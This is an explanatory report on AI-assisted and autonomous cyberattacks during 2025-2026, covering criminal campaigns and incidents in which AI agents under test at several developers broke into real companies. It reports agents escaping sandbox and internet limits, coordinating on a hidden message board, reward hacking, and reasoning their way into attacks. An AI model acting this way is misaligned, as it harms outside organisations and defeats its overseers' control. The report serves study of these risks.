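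Other critics thought there was little new in the attack. According to Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), the tools had existed for years and defenders could already detect them. Beaumont said that the attackers were not inventing anything, and Graham later agreed that the campaign had produced no fundamentally new techniques. This is a good argument against calling the campaign a technical breakthrough, but a weaker one against Anthropic's main claim, which concerned how few people the attackers needed. Even with existing tools, automation can let the same number of people attack more targets.

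Ars Technica also asked what the automation was worth if so few attacks succeeded, and whether people would have done better. Nobody can tell from the published evidence, which includes no comparable campaign by human hackers against the same organizations. A 13% success rate could be poor for an expert team that spends weeks on each target, but good for a group that spends an hour or two of its own time. Anthropic has not explained why the other attempts failed. Ordinary defences may have stopped them, Claude may have made mistakes, or Anthropic's bans may have interrupted them.

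Dan Tentler, the founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted the 90% figure because security professionals get flattery, refusals and invented answers from the same models. He told Ars Technica that he continued to "refuse to believe" that attackers could get so much more out of them. But the figure measures how much of the work Claude did, not how often it obeyed or succeeded. The false findings suggest that GTG-1002 had some of the same trouble.

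### Motives, including China's

Anthropic sells AI for security work, and its report advised security teams to use AI for defence. The security researcher Daniel Card dismissed the report as "marketing guff". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to frighten people into regulating open-source models out of existence. In his testimony, Graham used the campaign to argue for limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China, a policy that would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

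These interests are a reason to want independent evidence, especially for a figure as quotable as 90%, but they don't make the attack itself less likely to have happened. Anthropic had to admit that its safeguards had failed for up to two weeks and that its product had invented results, which was unlikely to help it sell the product. LeCun also had an interest, since Meta competed with Anthropic and had released open-weight models.

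The evidence for China's involvement is also mostly private. Anthropic cited overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups, as well as targets that would interest China's Ministry of State Security. The operators also kept Chinese office hours, took lunch breaks and stopped for a Chinese holiday. Another group could imitate this schedule fairly easily, so it is weak evidence by itself. Klein told CyberScoop that he could not reveal everything that pointed to China. China's foreign ministry said Anthropic had made the accusation without evidence, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes*.

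Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would choose a closely monitored American service when they could have built something in-house. She suggested they wanted the US government to notice. A simpler explanation is that Claude was better at the job than the models they could run themselves. Graham thought Claude's coding and agent skills had probably attracted the group.

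### What came out later

Some of the missing detail appeared in 2026. Guru and colleagues found that the group's 30 techniques covered 13 of the 14 ATT&CK tactics in use at the time, the kind of classification critics had asked for. They also gave GTG-1002 the maximum score of 100 on Anthropic's own risk scale. MITRE has since added the campaign to ATT&CK, attributing it to a group with a "likely" link to China. Both sources organize Anthropic's account, but neither includes an independent investigation of the victims' networks.

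Evidence from outside Anthropic shows that similar misuse occurs. SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the security company Hunt.io found servers with logs from a different campaign, in which Chinese attackers had used Claude Code and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The logs make Anthropic's account more plausible but don't confirm how much of GTG-1002's work Claude did.

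Anthropic's next major report on misuse, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), met a better reception. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, reports that security experts largely applauded it and that it included indicators of compromise. The report calls the 2025 espionage operation a "suspected" state-sponsored campaign, which is more cautious than the "high confidence" of the year before.

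The report also found that GTG-1002's methods had spread to every class of attacker that Anthropic investigated, from state services to individuals. Klein had called the harness the hardest part of the operation, but it was now less of an obstacle because publicly available agent software reproduced much of it. In most of the operations in the report, AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while people still chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data.

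## What have attackers done with AI agents in 2026?

During 2026, attackers went from using AI agents for parts of a break-in to letting at least one system break into websites without anyone approving its steps. Google's threat analysts documented most of this change in their quarterly reports, and several European authorities and one AI company reported further attacks in November and early December. The evidence varies a lot in quality. Investigators obtained the attackers' own files in some cases, but in others the public has little more than an official's statement that AI was involved.

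### An exploit with an invented rating

On May 11, Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed attackers had developed with AI. Prominent cybercriminals had teamed up to plan a mass attack on users of a popular open-source tool for managing computers through a web page. The exploit let an intruder who already had a valid password skip two-factor authentication, an extra check such as a code sent to a phone. Google worked with the tool's developer to deal with the flaw, and thinks it may have stopped the attack before it began.

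Google inferred the use of AI from the code itself. The program had many explanatory comments, as teaching material does, and was laid out like a textbook example. It also gave the flaw a severity rating, which a model had apparently made up. A criminal writing an exploit has little reason to include such a rating. Google had high confidence that a model had helped, but did not think it was Google's own model, Gemini.

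These clues are good evidence that a model wrote much of the program, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked for the code. Google also pointed to the type of flaw, an exception the tool's developer had written into the security check that contradicted the check's purpose. Conventional scanning software tends to miss such mistakes because it mostly looks for crashes and unsafe handling of input. A language model can compare what a program does with what its developer evidently wanted, but people who read code carefully also find these mistakes. Either way, criminals planned the campaign, so this was an AI-assisted attack.

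Google's May report also described a group with suspected links to China that had used ready-made agent software against a Japanese technology firm and a prominent East Asian cybersecurity platform. One tool kept a running record of what the agent had learned about the target's systems, which the agent used to choose its next step. Another used several agents to look for flaws and check that they were real. These are early steps in an attack, and Google reported no break-in at either organization. It concluded only that the tools together pointed towards agents that could search for weaknesses with very little supervision.

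PROMPTSPY, a malicious program for Android phones, runs a similar loop on the victim's device. It sends a description of the screen to a language model, which chooses where to tap or swipe next. ESET, the security company that discovered it, had described a narrow use of the model, to keep the malicious app from being closed. Google found that the goal was not fixed in the program, so the operators could probably give the model other tasks. The program depended on one of Google's own models, so Google could cut off its access. Google disabled the accounts and other resources behind the program, and found no infected apps in its app store.

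According to the same report, most attackers used language models mainly as other people do, for research and troubleshooting. Some did this on a large scale. A North Korean group sent thousands of repetitive requests to analyse known flaws and test exploits for them, work that Google thought would be impractical without AI.

### A campaign in under six hours

In its September report, Google described an attack in which agents had a much larger role. According to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, a criminal seeking money compromised an organization's cloud infrastructure and deployed a group of AI agents there. The criminal used a coding chatbot, a simple prompt and a set of written instructions for the agents. In less than six hours, the agents planned, built and carried out a campaign to steal credentials in bulk.

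Building the harness was the hardest part of the 2025 espionage campaign. Less than a year later, a criminal could get one running in six hours. The comparison is somewhat uneven, since collecting passwords wherever they can be found is simpler than breaking into a particular ministry. The six hours may also exclude the time spent writing the agents' instructions, which were ready beforehand.

CyberInsider dates the intrusion to the second quarter of 2026. It says the September report draws on investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident response business, as well as Google's tracking of attackers and detections on its own platforms. Investigators working inside a victim's systems can see what an intruder did and when, which is better evidence than the style of a program.

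Google still did not count this as a fully autonomous attack. Riley (2026) notes in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* that the company said in September it had not seen fully autonomous attack pipelines deployed against real targets. Two months later, it said it had. The two cases may differ little, since a person wrote the prompt for the six-hour campaign and a person also had to set up exploit_agent, the system Google described in November. We can't say how much they differ without a count of the decisions people made in each.

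The six-hour campaign took place between April and June but became public only in September. Attacks from late 2026 will presumably become public after a similar delay, so the known cases probably understate how common such attacks were by December.

### What Google found on the server

The evidence for the first attack run from end to end by AI came from a staging server, a computer used to prepare and run attacks, that the attackers had mistakenly left exposed to the internet. Riley reports that Google found exploit_agent on the server, connected to several language models, some commercial and others running on the attackers' own machines. The server also held data taken from victims and scripts for other parts of a break-in, including one that removed the hidden access points rival attackers had left on the same websites.

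Google's judgement rests on the design of exploit_agent and on the stolen data. The design shows that the software could find a flaw, write an exploit and launch it without human approval. The stolen data shows that someone or something had broken into the victims' systems. Together they make it likely that exploit_agent broke in unattended, but they are not a step-by-step record of an intrusion, which would let investigators check whether the software or a person took each step.

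It is also unclear how much of the attack "end to end" covers. Otto quotes Google as saying that attackers had used these tools "to fully automate vulnerability discovery and exploitation", which are the steps up to and including the break-in. The scripts on the server could have done what came next, such as exploring the network and guessing passwords, and either an agent or a person could have started them. Otto's own summary makes the broader claim that no human was in the loop at any stage of the intrusion.

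Mancini (2026), in *Google*, an article for The Hill, reports that the company's analysts placed the threat at "Stage 5", where AI models carry out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator involved. Yet Google said in its statement on the same report that no human was involved in finding flaws or building attacks. Both descriptions can be right if the operator starts the system and collects what it steals but approves nothing in between.

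How well exploit_agent worked is unknown. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that Google did not disclose how many organizations the system had successfully attacked, and acknowledged that some exploits written by AI had failed. The system could leave much the same things on a server whether it broke into many of the websites it tried or very few. The Russian-language comments are the only published clue to who was behind it, and Google named no group or state. Such comments suggest which language the operators read, but not where they live or whom they work for.

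Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, said attackers were still mostly targeting known flaws that organizations had not fixed, but much faster and on a larger scale. Riley reports one likely reason. To find a zero-day, an attacker may have to search an entire program for a mistake that might not be there. A vendor's fix confirms that a flaw existed and narrows the search to what the vendor just changed.

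In late August, attackers exploited two zero-day flaws in PaperCut's printer-management software. Once the flaws were public, security researchers used language models to produce working exploits in less than a day. Four days after the disclosure, the monitoring company GreyNoise saw a campaign, probably using AI-written exploits, that went on to hit hundreds of organizations. At one organization, the intruders went from their first foothold to an account that controls the whole Windows network within minutes. People may have directed every part of the campaign, but AI probably shortened the wait for a working exploit.

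Many of these exploits are useless, however. After vendors fixed two flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, on October 21, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Otto reports that most of them did not work and that AI had probably generated them. Because AI has made it so easy to publish exploits that fail, the number in circulation is a poor measure of the danger.

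### More zero-days, for uncertain reasons

The jump to 22 exploited zero-days in August is the statistic people are most likely to read as proof of AI's effect. The increase is unusual. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports 90 for all of 2025, or 7.5 a month, after 78 in 2024 and a record 100 in 2023. Earlier in 2026, the monthly figure was 11. If that rate held from January to July, the total by the end of August was about 99, nearly equal to the full-year record.

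Chance is an unlikely explanation for August's zero-day count, though such a month is less remarkable than a simple calculation suggests. If zero-days turned up independently at a rate of 11 a month, a month with 22 or more would occur about once in 400 months. But attackers often need several flaws for one break-in, as with the two in PaperCut's software, and one busy group can add several to the count. A few more months of data would help.

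Even a lasting rise in Google's count would not show that AI had caused it, because the count does not record how attackers found the flaws. Defenders also have AI, and if it helps them notice attacks they would once have missed, the count will rise even if attackers do nothing differently.

Another set of Google figures has the same problem. Greig (2026) reports in The Record that vendors and researchers disclosed 5,045 vulnerabilities in January 2026 and 10,740 in August. Nobody had been caught exploiting most of them. Attackers exploited 141 of the flaws disclosed from January through August, compared with 127 in all of 2025, a rise from about 11 a month to about 18. Google attributed the increase in exploitation to the rapid use of dangerous exploits "rather than a flood of new zero-days".

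That explanation, from September 30, is hard to reconcile with the figure of 22 that Google published in November, since both cover August. The analysts may have learned of more August cases in the meantime, or counted them differently. Google's researchers said in September it was possible that attackers chose known flaws over new ones because they found it easier or more efficient to have AI study fixes than to discover zero-days. Kelli Vanderlee, a senior Google analyst, said they expected AI-assisted discovery and exploitation of flaws to keep growing in the short to medium term.

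### Attack software that anyone can download

While exploit_agent appears to have been one group's own system, most cases reported in the autumn involved agentic offensive frameworks that anyone can get. Marchive (2026), in *La vague de l’AI agentique offensive s’étend*, writes that a wave of attacks using these frameworks began in Asia in September and has been spreading since. This fits what Google saw. Riley reports that one attacker used a customized version of PentAGI from late August to early October to scan a wide range of organizations in Asia for flaws, and that another attacker used CAIRN during an intrusion in the American aerospace sector.

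In both cases, Google describes the software as automating separate steps of an attack. Scanning a company for flaws is only an early step toward stealing its data. By October 30, though, Google and Mandiant were describing recent intrusions as "highly automated" and publishing advice on how to recover from them.

The framework that appears most often is ARTEX, an open-source program released in July that uses commercial AI models to find and exploit flaws. In mid-November, the FBI warned that both criminals and states were using it widely to breach government agencies and organizations in dozens of critical sectors around the world. In some intrusions, attackers gained administrator-level access less than three hours after first targeting a system. *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026) reports the warning and the best-known attack linked to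 ARTEX.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, noticed the first signs of that attack on October 22 but confirmed it only four weeks later, after POLITICO had reported it. Systems for payroll, leave requests, medical expenses and translation were reportedly down for more than ten days. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said investigators had found no evidence of a data breach affecting staff broadly and knew of no ransom demand. But the Commission notified "affected individuals", so the attackers may have reached some people's data.

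The Commission caused at least part of the disruption itself by taking several services offline as a precaution. That was reasonable, because such an attack may move faster than people can investigate it. But it means the ten days without payroll software reflect the disruption from the whole incident, including the Commission's response, rather than just what the agent managed to do.

There is little public evidence that an agent was involved. Regnier called the attack an "AI-generated cyber campaign" without naming a tool or a motive. POLITICO reported that CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, had identified the tool as ARTEX. Nobody has said publicly which steps the software carried out, how far it got, or whether people directed it. An attacker can use ARTEX just to find a way in and do everything else by hand.

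Shaun Williams of the security company SentinelOne thought the particular tool mattered less than the wide availability of such tools, which let attackers find and exploit flaws in internet-facing devices faster, for less money and with less skill. That seems right, because if ARTEX disappeared, its users could switch to one of several alternatives.

### Five cases in Switzerland

On November 26, Florian Schütz, the director of Switzerland's cybersecurity agency, said that attackers using AI agents had carried out five confirmed attacks in the country, the first of their kind there, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). Four of the five succeeded, including two of the three that targeted operators of critical infrastructure, which in Switzerland include suppliers of electricity, drinking water and telecommunications.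 None caused a major disruption, and nobody knows who was responsible.

Two days earlier, the agency had said in a notice that the agents had compromised the victim's systems in every case known at the time. It has not explained the difference. The simplest explanation is that it learned of the failed attack during those two days.

Four out of five can't be read as the AI agents' success rate, because the victims came forward voluntarily, all within a few days, and an organization is more likely to notice and report a break-in than a failed attempt. For each attack the agency heard about, there may have been hundreds of failures that looked like the unwanted traffic every web server receives. A breach at an electricity supplier could also mean only that an agent broke into an office computer. The absence of major disruption suggests that the agents either did not reach the equipment that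 runs the service or did nothing to it.

The Swiss agency described agents that often look for known flaws, attack many targets in parallel and change their methods when a defence stops them. It named ARTEX and another framework, CyberStrikeAI, as examples of available tools, but did not say they were used in the five cases. It also found that the number of AI attack tools freely reachable online had nearly doubled since October. This does not necessarily mean more attacks, since several tools may have the same users.

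The same article describes a bulletin from CSIRT Italia, the Italian government's incident response team. The bulletin is stronger evidence in one respect, because it covers cases the team observed itself. In these cases, agents directed by AI broke into a large number of systems within a few hours. The agents adapted within seconds, worked in parallel without human input, and combined flaws, faulty settings and stolen credentials. Unlike the Swiss agency, CSIRT Italia did not say how many victims there were, so the scale is hard to judge. In Britain, the NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, a wider category that includes attacks directed by people.

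All three agencies published within one week in late November. The timing may reflect a surge in attacks that month, but agencies also read one another's warnings. Once the FBI named ARTEX, investigators elsewhere knew what to look for, and victims had a reason to report what they might otherwise have dismissed as an ordinary break-in.

### Two weeks against Perplexity

The most detailed account of an agent at work in this period is of a failed attack on Perplexity, an AI search company. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) describes two weeks of attempts in late October and early November. The agent sought credentials that would let it use two of the newest AI models through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models. It got no access to Perplexity's internal services, private customer data or secrets.

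Perplexity's agent product flagged the activity on November 2, five to nine days after the attacker had created the first accounts. At one point, the accounts sent about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes, or about 60 per second on average, with peaks above 200. The attacker connected through roughly 290 intermediary machines and spread the requests across more than 40 disposable accounts so that no single account would reveal the whole pattern.

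The speed is impressive but doesn't show that AI was in charge. Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, said the requests included guesses at 28,000 addresses within the company's systems, and simple programs have made guesses like that for decades. A language model wouldn't need to process each guess, so the agent probably started scripts to make them and then looked at the results.

How the agent responded to failure is better evidence of its autonomy. After Perplexity's defences blocked one way of retrieving pages, the agent switched to a different kind of tool. It also looked for leaked credentials outside Perplexity's own systems, in public code and in software packages the company had published. The agent recovered from errors well enough and kept to its goal for two weeks, but it never found a weakness it could use.

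Here, too, the attackers had left a server exposed. Its working folders for the campaign held more than 10,000 files, including scripts, logs and stolen material. The agent ran on CAIRN, the framework from the aerospace intrusion, and worked almost entirely by itself, according to The Hacker News. Some of the folders concerned two other companies, which nobody has named. Markovic (2026), in *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies*, reports that the same agent stole secrets from both, and The Hacker News says these included cloud credentials.

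An attacker with a cheap agent can accept one failure for two successes. The failed attack on Perplexity would have cost the operator little beyond computing time. If the stolen credentials gave access to AI models, somebody else could have paid for that too, as with the stolen accounts described earlier. An agent that steals access to the models it runs on could in principle keep running at its victims' expense. There is evidence that somebody gave this agent that goal, but none that it achieved it.

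Perplexity stands to benefit from the story because it sells the agent product that raised the alarm, and catching an AI attacker is good advertising for that product. But the theft at the other two companies doesn't improve Perplexity's reputation, and the number of files on the server suggests there was plenty to examine.

### How good the evidence is

The table below grades the cases by the source of the claim. "First-hand evidence" means the investigators examined the attackers' files or the victims' systems. "Agency statement" means a public body vouches for the case without publishing its evidence. Where journalists made the details public, the table names them.

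| Date | Who reports it | Outcome | What the agent did | Basis for calling it autonomous | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported May 11 | Google | Planned mass attack, perhaps prevented | Helped find a flaw and write an exploit | None: people ran the campaign | First-hand: the exploit's code |
| Reported May 11 | Google | No break-in reported at a Japanese technology firm | Looked for flaws and checked them | Google's analysis of the tools | First-hand, with few details |
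| April to June | Google, through ITPro and CyberInsider | Credentials stolen in bulk | Helped plan and build the campaign, then ran it, in under six hours | Agents followed written instructions; Google did not count it as fully autonomous | First-hand, through the press |
| Detected October 22 | European Commission, through Martin | Staff services disrupted for more than ten days | Undisclosed | None published | Official statement; name of the tool from the press |
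| Late October to early November | Perplexity, through The Hacker News | Failed | Searched for credentials for two weeks | Changes of method in the company's records; files on the attacker's server | First-hand, through the press |
| Same campaign | Markovic and The Hacker News | Credentials stolen from two unnamed companies | Worked from the same server | Files on that server | Press |
| Mid-November warning | FBI, through Martin | Breaches of government agencies and others | Some intrusions reached privileged access in under three hours | Use of ARTEX | Agency statement |
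| Reported November 16 | Google, through Otto and Riley | Data stolen, mainly French websites targeted | Found flaws, wrote exploits and launched them | Design of the software, with victims' data beside it | First-hand, through the press |
| Late November | Swiss cybersecurity agency, through The Hacker News | Four of five attacks succeeded | Broke into IT systems | The agency's assessment | Agency statement, from victims' reports |
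| Late November | CSIRT Italia, through The Hacker News | Many systems compromised within hours | Combined flaws, faulty settings and credentials | The agency's own observations | Agency statement |

The grades measure how much the public can check, so a low grade doesn't mean a claim is probably false. The Commission has good reasons not to describe its defences while an investigation is open, and the FBI presumably knows more than it published. But the Perplexity case, where the agent failed, shows far more about what AI agents can do on their own than the Commission's ten days of disruption does.

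Investigators can use three main kinds of evidence to tell whether an agent acted alone, and each has gaps. A victim's records show what happened and how fast, but a person using good scripts can leave much the same records. The attacker's server may hold the agent's instructions and logs of what it tried. The model's developer can see the attacker's requests if they went through a monitored service, but not what people did elsewhere. Anthropic had this last kind of evidence for its 2026 misuse report.

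None of the cases in the table combines all three. For exploit_agent, Google had the server and some information about the victims. Google could in principle ask the companies whose models the system used for their records, but the system also used models the attackers hosted themselves, and any records from those exist only on the attackers' machines.

Investigators also relied on attackers' carelessness in two of the best-documented cases. The operators of exploit_agent and the attacker who targeted Perplexity both left servers open to anyone who came across them, as did the Chinese attackers whose logs Hunt.io found in June. When an attacker secures the server, investigators have only the victim's evidence. Public reports are therefore skewed towards careless operators and conspicuous agents, and provide little evidence of whether a disciplined group has used an agent for months without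 anyone noticing.

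## What happened when AI agents under test broke into real systems?

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face announced that an AI agent system working by itself had broken into part of its infrastructure. The company did not know who was behind the attack and reported it to law enforcement. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents were its own. They had been taking a hacking test, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. Other AI developers then checked their own tests for similar cases, and several found them.

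These break-ins are better documented than most criminal attacks because the developers kept logs of what their agents did, usually including the reasoning the models wrote as they worked.

### The breach of Hugging Face

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a piece of software to find a hidden string. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from an internal research model, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which is about the same size, also took part. OpenAI had left off many of the safeguards it uses for customers because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities.

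OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. They got around both restrictions by exploiting previously unknown flaws in supporting software, and began communicating on an improvised message board. Agents stuck on their tasks looked for answers on other companies' systems, and guessed that Hugging Face might have them.

One agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed on the internet. Agents then used these with zero-day vulnerabilities to run commands on Hugging Face's servers. Over the weekend of July 11, they spread to several groups of servers, took full control of at least one machine, and collected more credentials and some private data. They also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services. Later in July, they attacked OpenAI itself and gained administrator rights over one of its research clusters.

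Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign that the agents altered public models or datasets. The company still had to rebuild the affected machines and replace the credentials. OpenAI adds that the agents copied some private test data into a public dataset.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, through a detection system that uses a language model to sort security alerts. OpenAI's alert came on July 19, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion. In its first statement, OpenAI said its security team discovered the activity internally, but Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not connect its test with the breach until it contacted Hugging Face about exposed credentials.

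There had been earlier warnings. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On July 4, the agents' activity crashed the software they were misusing. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed testing, but by July 8 the agents were communicating and reaching the internet again. The people who led the July response had not known about the message board.

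### Why the agents kept going

OpenAI concluded that the agents were mainly trying to cheat by getting a high score in a way the developers did not intend, which researchers call reward hacking. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. The agents rarely gave up, even when a task seemed impossible.

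Most of the agents had already worked out the right answer from the test's public code, but they believed the scoring also checked whether they had used the intended method. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, so breaking into Hugging Face could not improve their scores.

The agents also influenced one another. One hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems until another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as permission and went ahead. Other agents refused to take part because they considered the activity unethical, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. So the same model could join the attack or refuse, depending partly on what it had just read.

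An experiment by Anthropic supports OpenAI's explanation. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the attack, with easy exploits, to test whether its models were willing to carry it out. None of its production models attacked the simulated Hugging Face. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to be more willing to cheat attacked it in 38% of runs. This shows that a habit of cheating in training can carry over to this kind of behaviour, though it doesn't prove what caused the real attack.

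### Four incidents at Anthropic

Anthropic began reviewing its own tests two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three break-ins the company found among 141,006 test runs. The company found a fourth in August, then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

All four happened in capture-the-flag tasks from the same outside partner, Irregular. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left a connection open. The instructions did not state which systems the models were allowed to attack.

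| Model | Assigned task | What it did to real systems | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Break into a test machine, which it accidentally made unreachable | Gained administrator access to an outside organization's machine, collected credentials and read one person's personal information | It ran out of tokens |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Find a user's name in a fictional company's chat application | Attacked a real company with a nearly identical name in four runs; in the most aggressive one, downloaded users' data and deleted an account | It lost access |
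| Claude Mythos 5 | Break into a fictional company | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Break into a test machine, which shut down partway through | Broke into an unrelated company's system, downloaded files and installed a remote-control script | It recognized that the company was real and stopped |

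The first three break-ins that Anthropic disclosed needed only basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, whereas OpenAI's agents had used several zero-days. Of the three organizations affected in Anthropic's cases, the two it could reach at first had not detected the activity. However, the software repository's own security systems removed the malicious package within an hour.

The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task once it detected it had broken its own target. The command for giving up did not work, and the model tried to give up seven more times during the run. A working way to stop might have prevented that incident.

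The research model's decision to stop, which looked reassuring in Anthropic's first report, seems to have been partly luck. When the company later replayed that moment many times, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays, though it might have stopped later in others.

### Incidents at AISI, Meta and Google

AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would. Their task was to get into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden string. In ten of the 122 runs, agents took unauthorized action against real people and organizations.

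AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that AISI tested seven models and that, in the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) quotes AISI's technical paper as saying that the attempts failed and caused no known harm.

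Paubox reports that AISI discovered the problem on July 28, when it noticed unusual data transfers through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The institute contained the incident within about an hour. It later disabled access to the models and briefed the NCSC.

AISI had turned off some of the models' safeguards, and it acknowledged that it had not explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do on the internet, according to Pinsent Masons. However, OpenAI notes that the instructions identified the simulated networks the agents could attack and named several systems that were off limits.

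Agents went outside the limits in 8% of AISI's runs, but in only six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first review. The two figures are not comparable because every agent in AISI's test had internet access, while many of those in Anthropic's review may never have had a working connection, and so may have had no way to attack a real company.

Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported Meta's case in August 2026, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. Including OpenAI and Anthropic, four developers have now had such incidents, so careless testing or an unusual model at one company cannot explain them all.

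### Misuse, accident or misaligned behaviour

The 2025 espionage campaign was misuse, because people deliberately used Claude to do harm. In an accident, nobody intends the harm. For example, someone may connect a test machine to the internet by mistake or give an agent false information about its surroundings. An agent's behaviour is misaligned when it does something its developers don't want, even though it has enough information to recognize that it should stop. One incident can involve both an accident and misaligned behaviour.

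In July, Anthropic considered its own incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It thought the models had attacked real companies because they believed, arguably with good reason, that everything was a simulation. In September, after a longer investigation, it withdrew that explanation and identified two kinds of misaligned behaviour. One was biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing. The other was recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a narrow task.

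The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. During the incident, the model clearly recognized signs of the real internet in only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic then showed the same material, one piece at a time, to separate copies of Mythos 5, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. So the model could recognize these signs, but interpreted them differently once it was pursuing a plan.

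Anthropic also replayed the moment when Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the malicious package, changing the information given to the model. With clearer signs that the target was real, the share of replays in which the model's output described it as real or possibly real rose from about 11% to 88%. But the model went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without these signs. It stopped pursuing that route only when given an explicit message that the machine was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

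Reminders about the limits of the task worked best when they were recent. Mythos 5 stopped immediately 90% of the time when a reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three turns since the reminder. A rule given at the start of a test that lasts many hours may therefore have little effect by the end.

Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It knew that it was attacking a real company but assumed that the company had agreed to take part, and it almost never checked whether it had permission. In replays, it acted against the company about 69% of the time. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted cut this to about 23%, and an explicit prohibition from the operator cut it to zero.

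The models' beliefs are harder to determine. Anthropic found hints in Mythos 5's internal activity that the model had doubts it did not write down, but considers them inconclusive. Anthropic also has an interest in how people judge its products. Its second assessment is more credible because it is less flattering than the first. METR has agreed to investigate independently.

Anthropic believes none of its incidents would have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated. The faulty setup made the attacks possible, but the models still carried them out. OpenAI's case was less of an accident, because its agents broke through the isolation themselves and some noted that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorized.

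Training can reduce this behaviour. Anthropic left some exercises on respecting boundaries out of Mythos 5's final training, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy, and now calls that a mistake. In a simulated version of the incidents, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The rates for the two newer models may be too high, since those models did harm only when they said the situation was simulated, which it was.

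### What the break-ins add to the evidence

All the successful break-ins were autonomous AI cyberattacks, and no person had chosen the victims. The developers could check this in the agents' records. For the Hugging Face breach, they could also compare those records with the victim's log of more than 17,000 events.

The incidents also came before the first unattended attack by criminals that Google reported, in November 2026. The early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into an outside organization's machine in January, so Google's case can be a first only among intentional attacks.

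The Hugging Face breach also provides some evidence about how agents fare against active defenders, which AISI's simulated networks lack. The company's defenders noticed the agents and removed them. But the attack lasted about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, and the agents had obtained credentials by then. This was only one breach, and other companies might do better or worse.

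An ordinary criminal could not necessarily have done the same in July. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never available to the public, and few criminals could pay for an operation of that size. OpenAI paid to run the model, which used huge amounts of computing for some tasks. About 1,200 agents took part in the message board, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), which cites the state's complaint.

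Safeguards would also have made a difference. OpenAI found that its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym when they ran with ChatGPT's usual harness and instructions. But that result concerns agents that go too far on their own, and is little evidence of what they would do if someone asked them to attack a company. Anthropic's tests of its misuse classifiers are more relevant to criminal use. The company found that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth.

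The agents also had a different goal from a criminal's. They were looking for a test answer, not trying to sell data, demand a ransom or stay in the network for months. A criminal's agent would need to recognize valuable data and turn it into money. But a criminal could choose an easier target than Hugging Face, and would have no reason to let an agent debate whether the attack was ethical.

Hugging Face could not tell from its records that the breach was an accident. It suspected that an attacker was using either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight one. If OpenAI had not come forward, the breach might have been blamed on an unknown criminal or state.

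### The lawsuit against OpenAI

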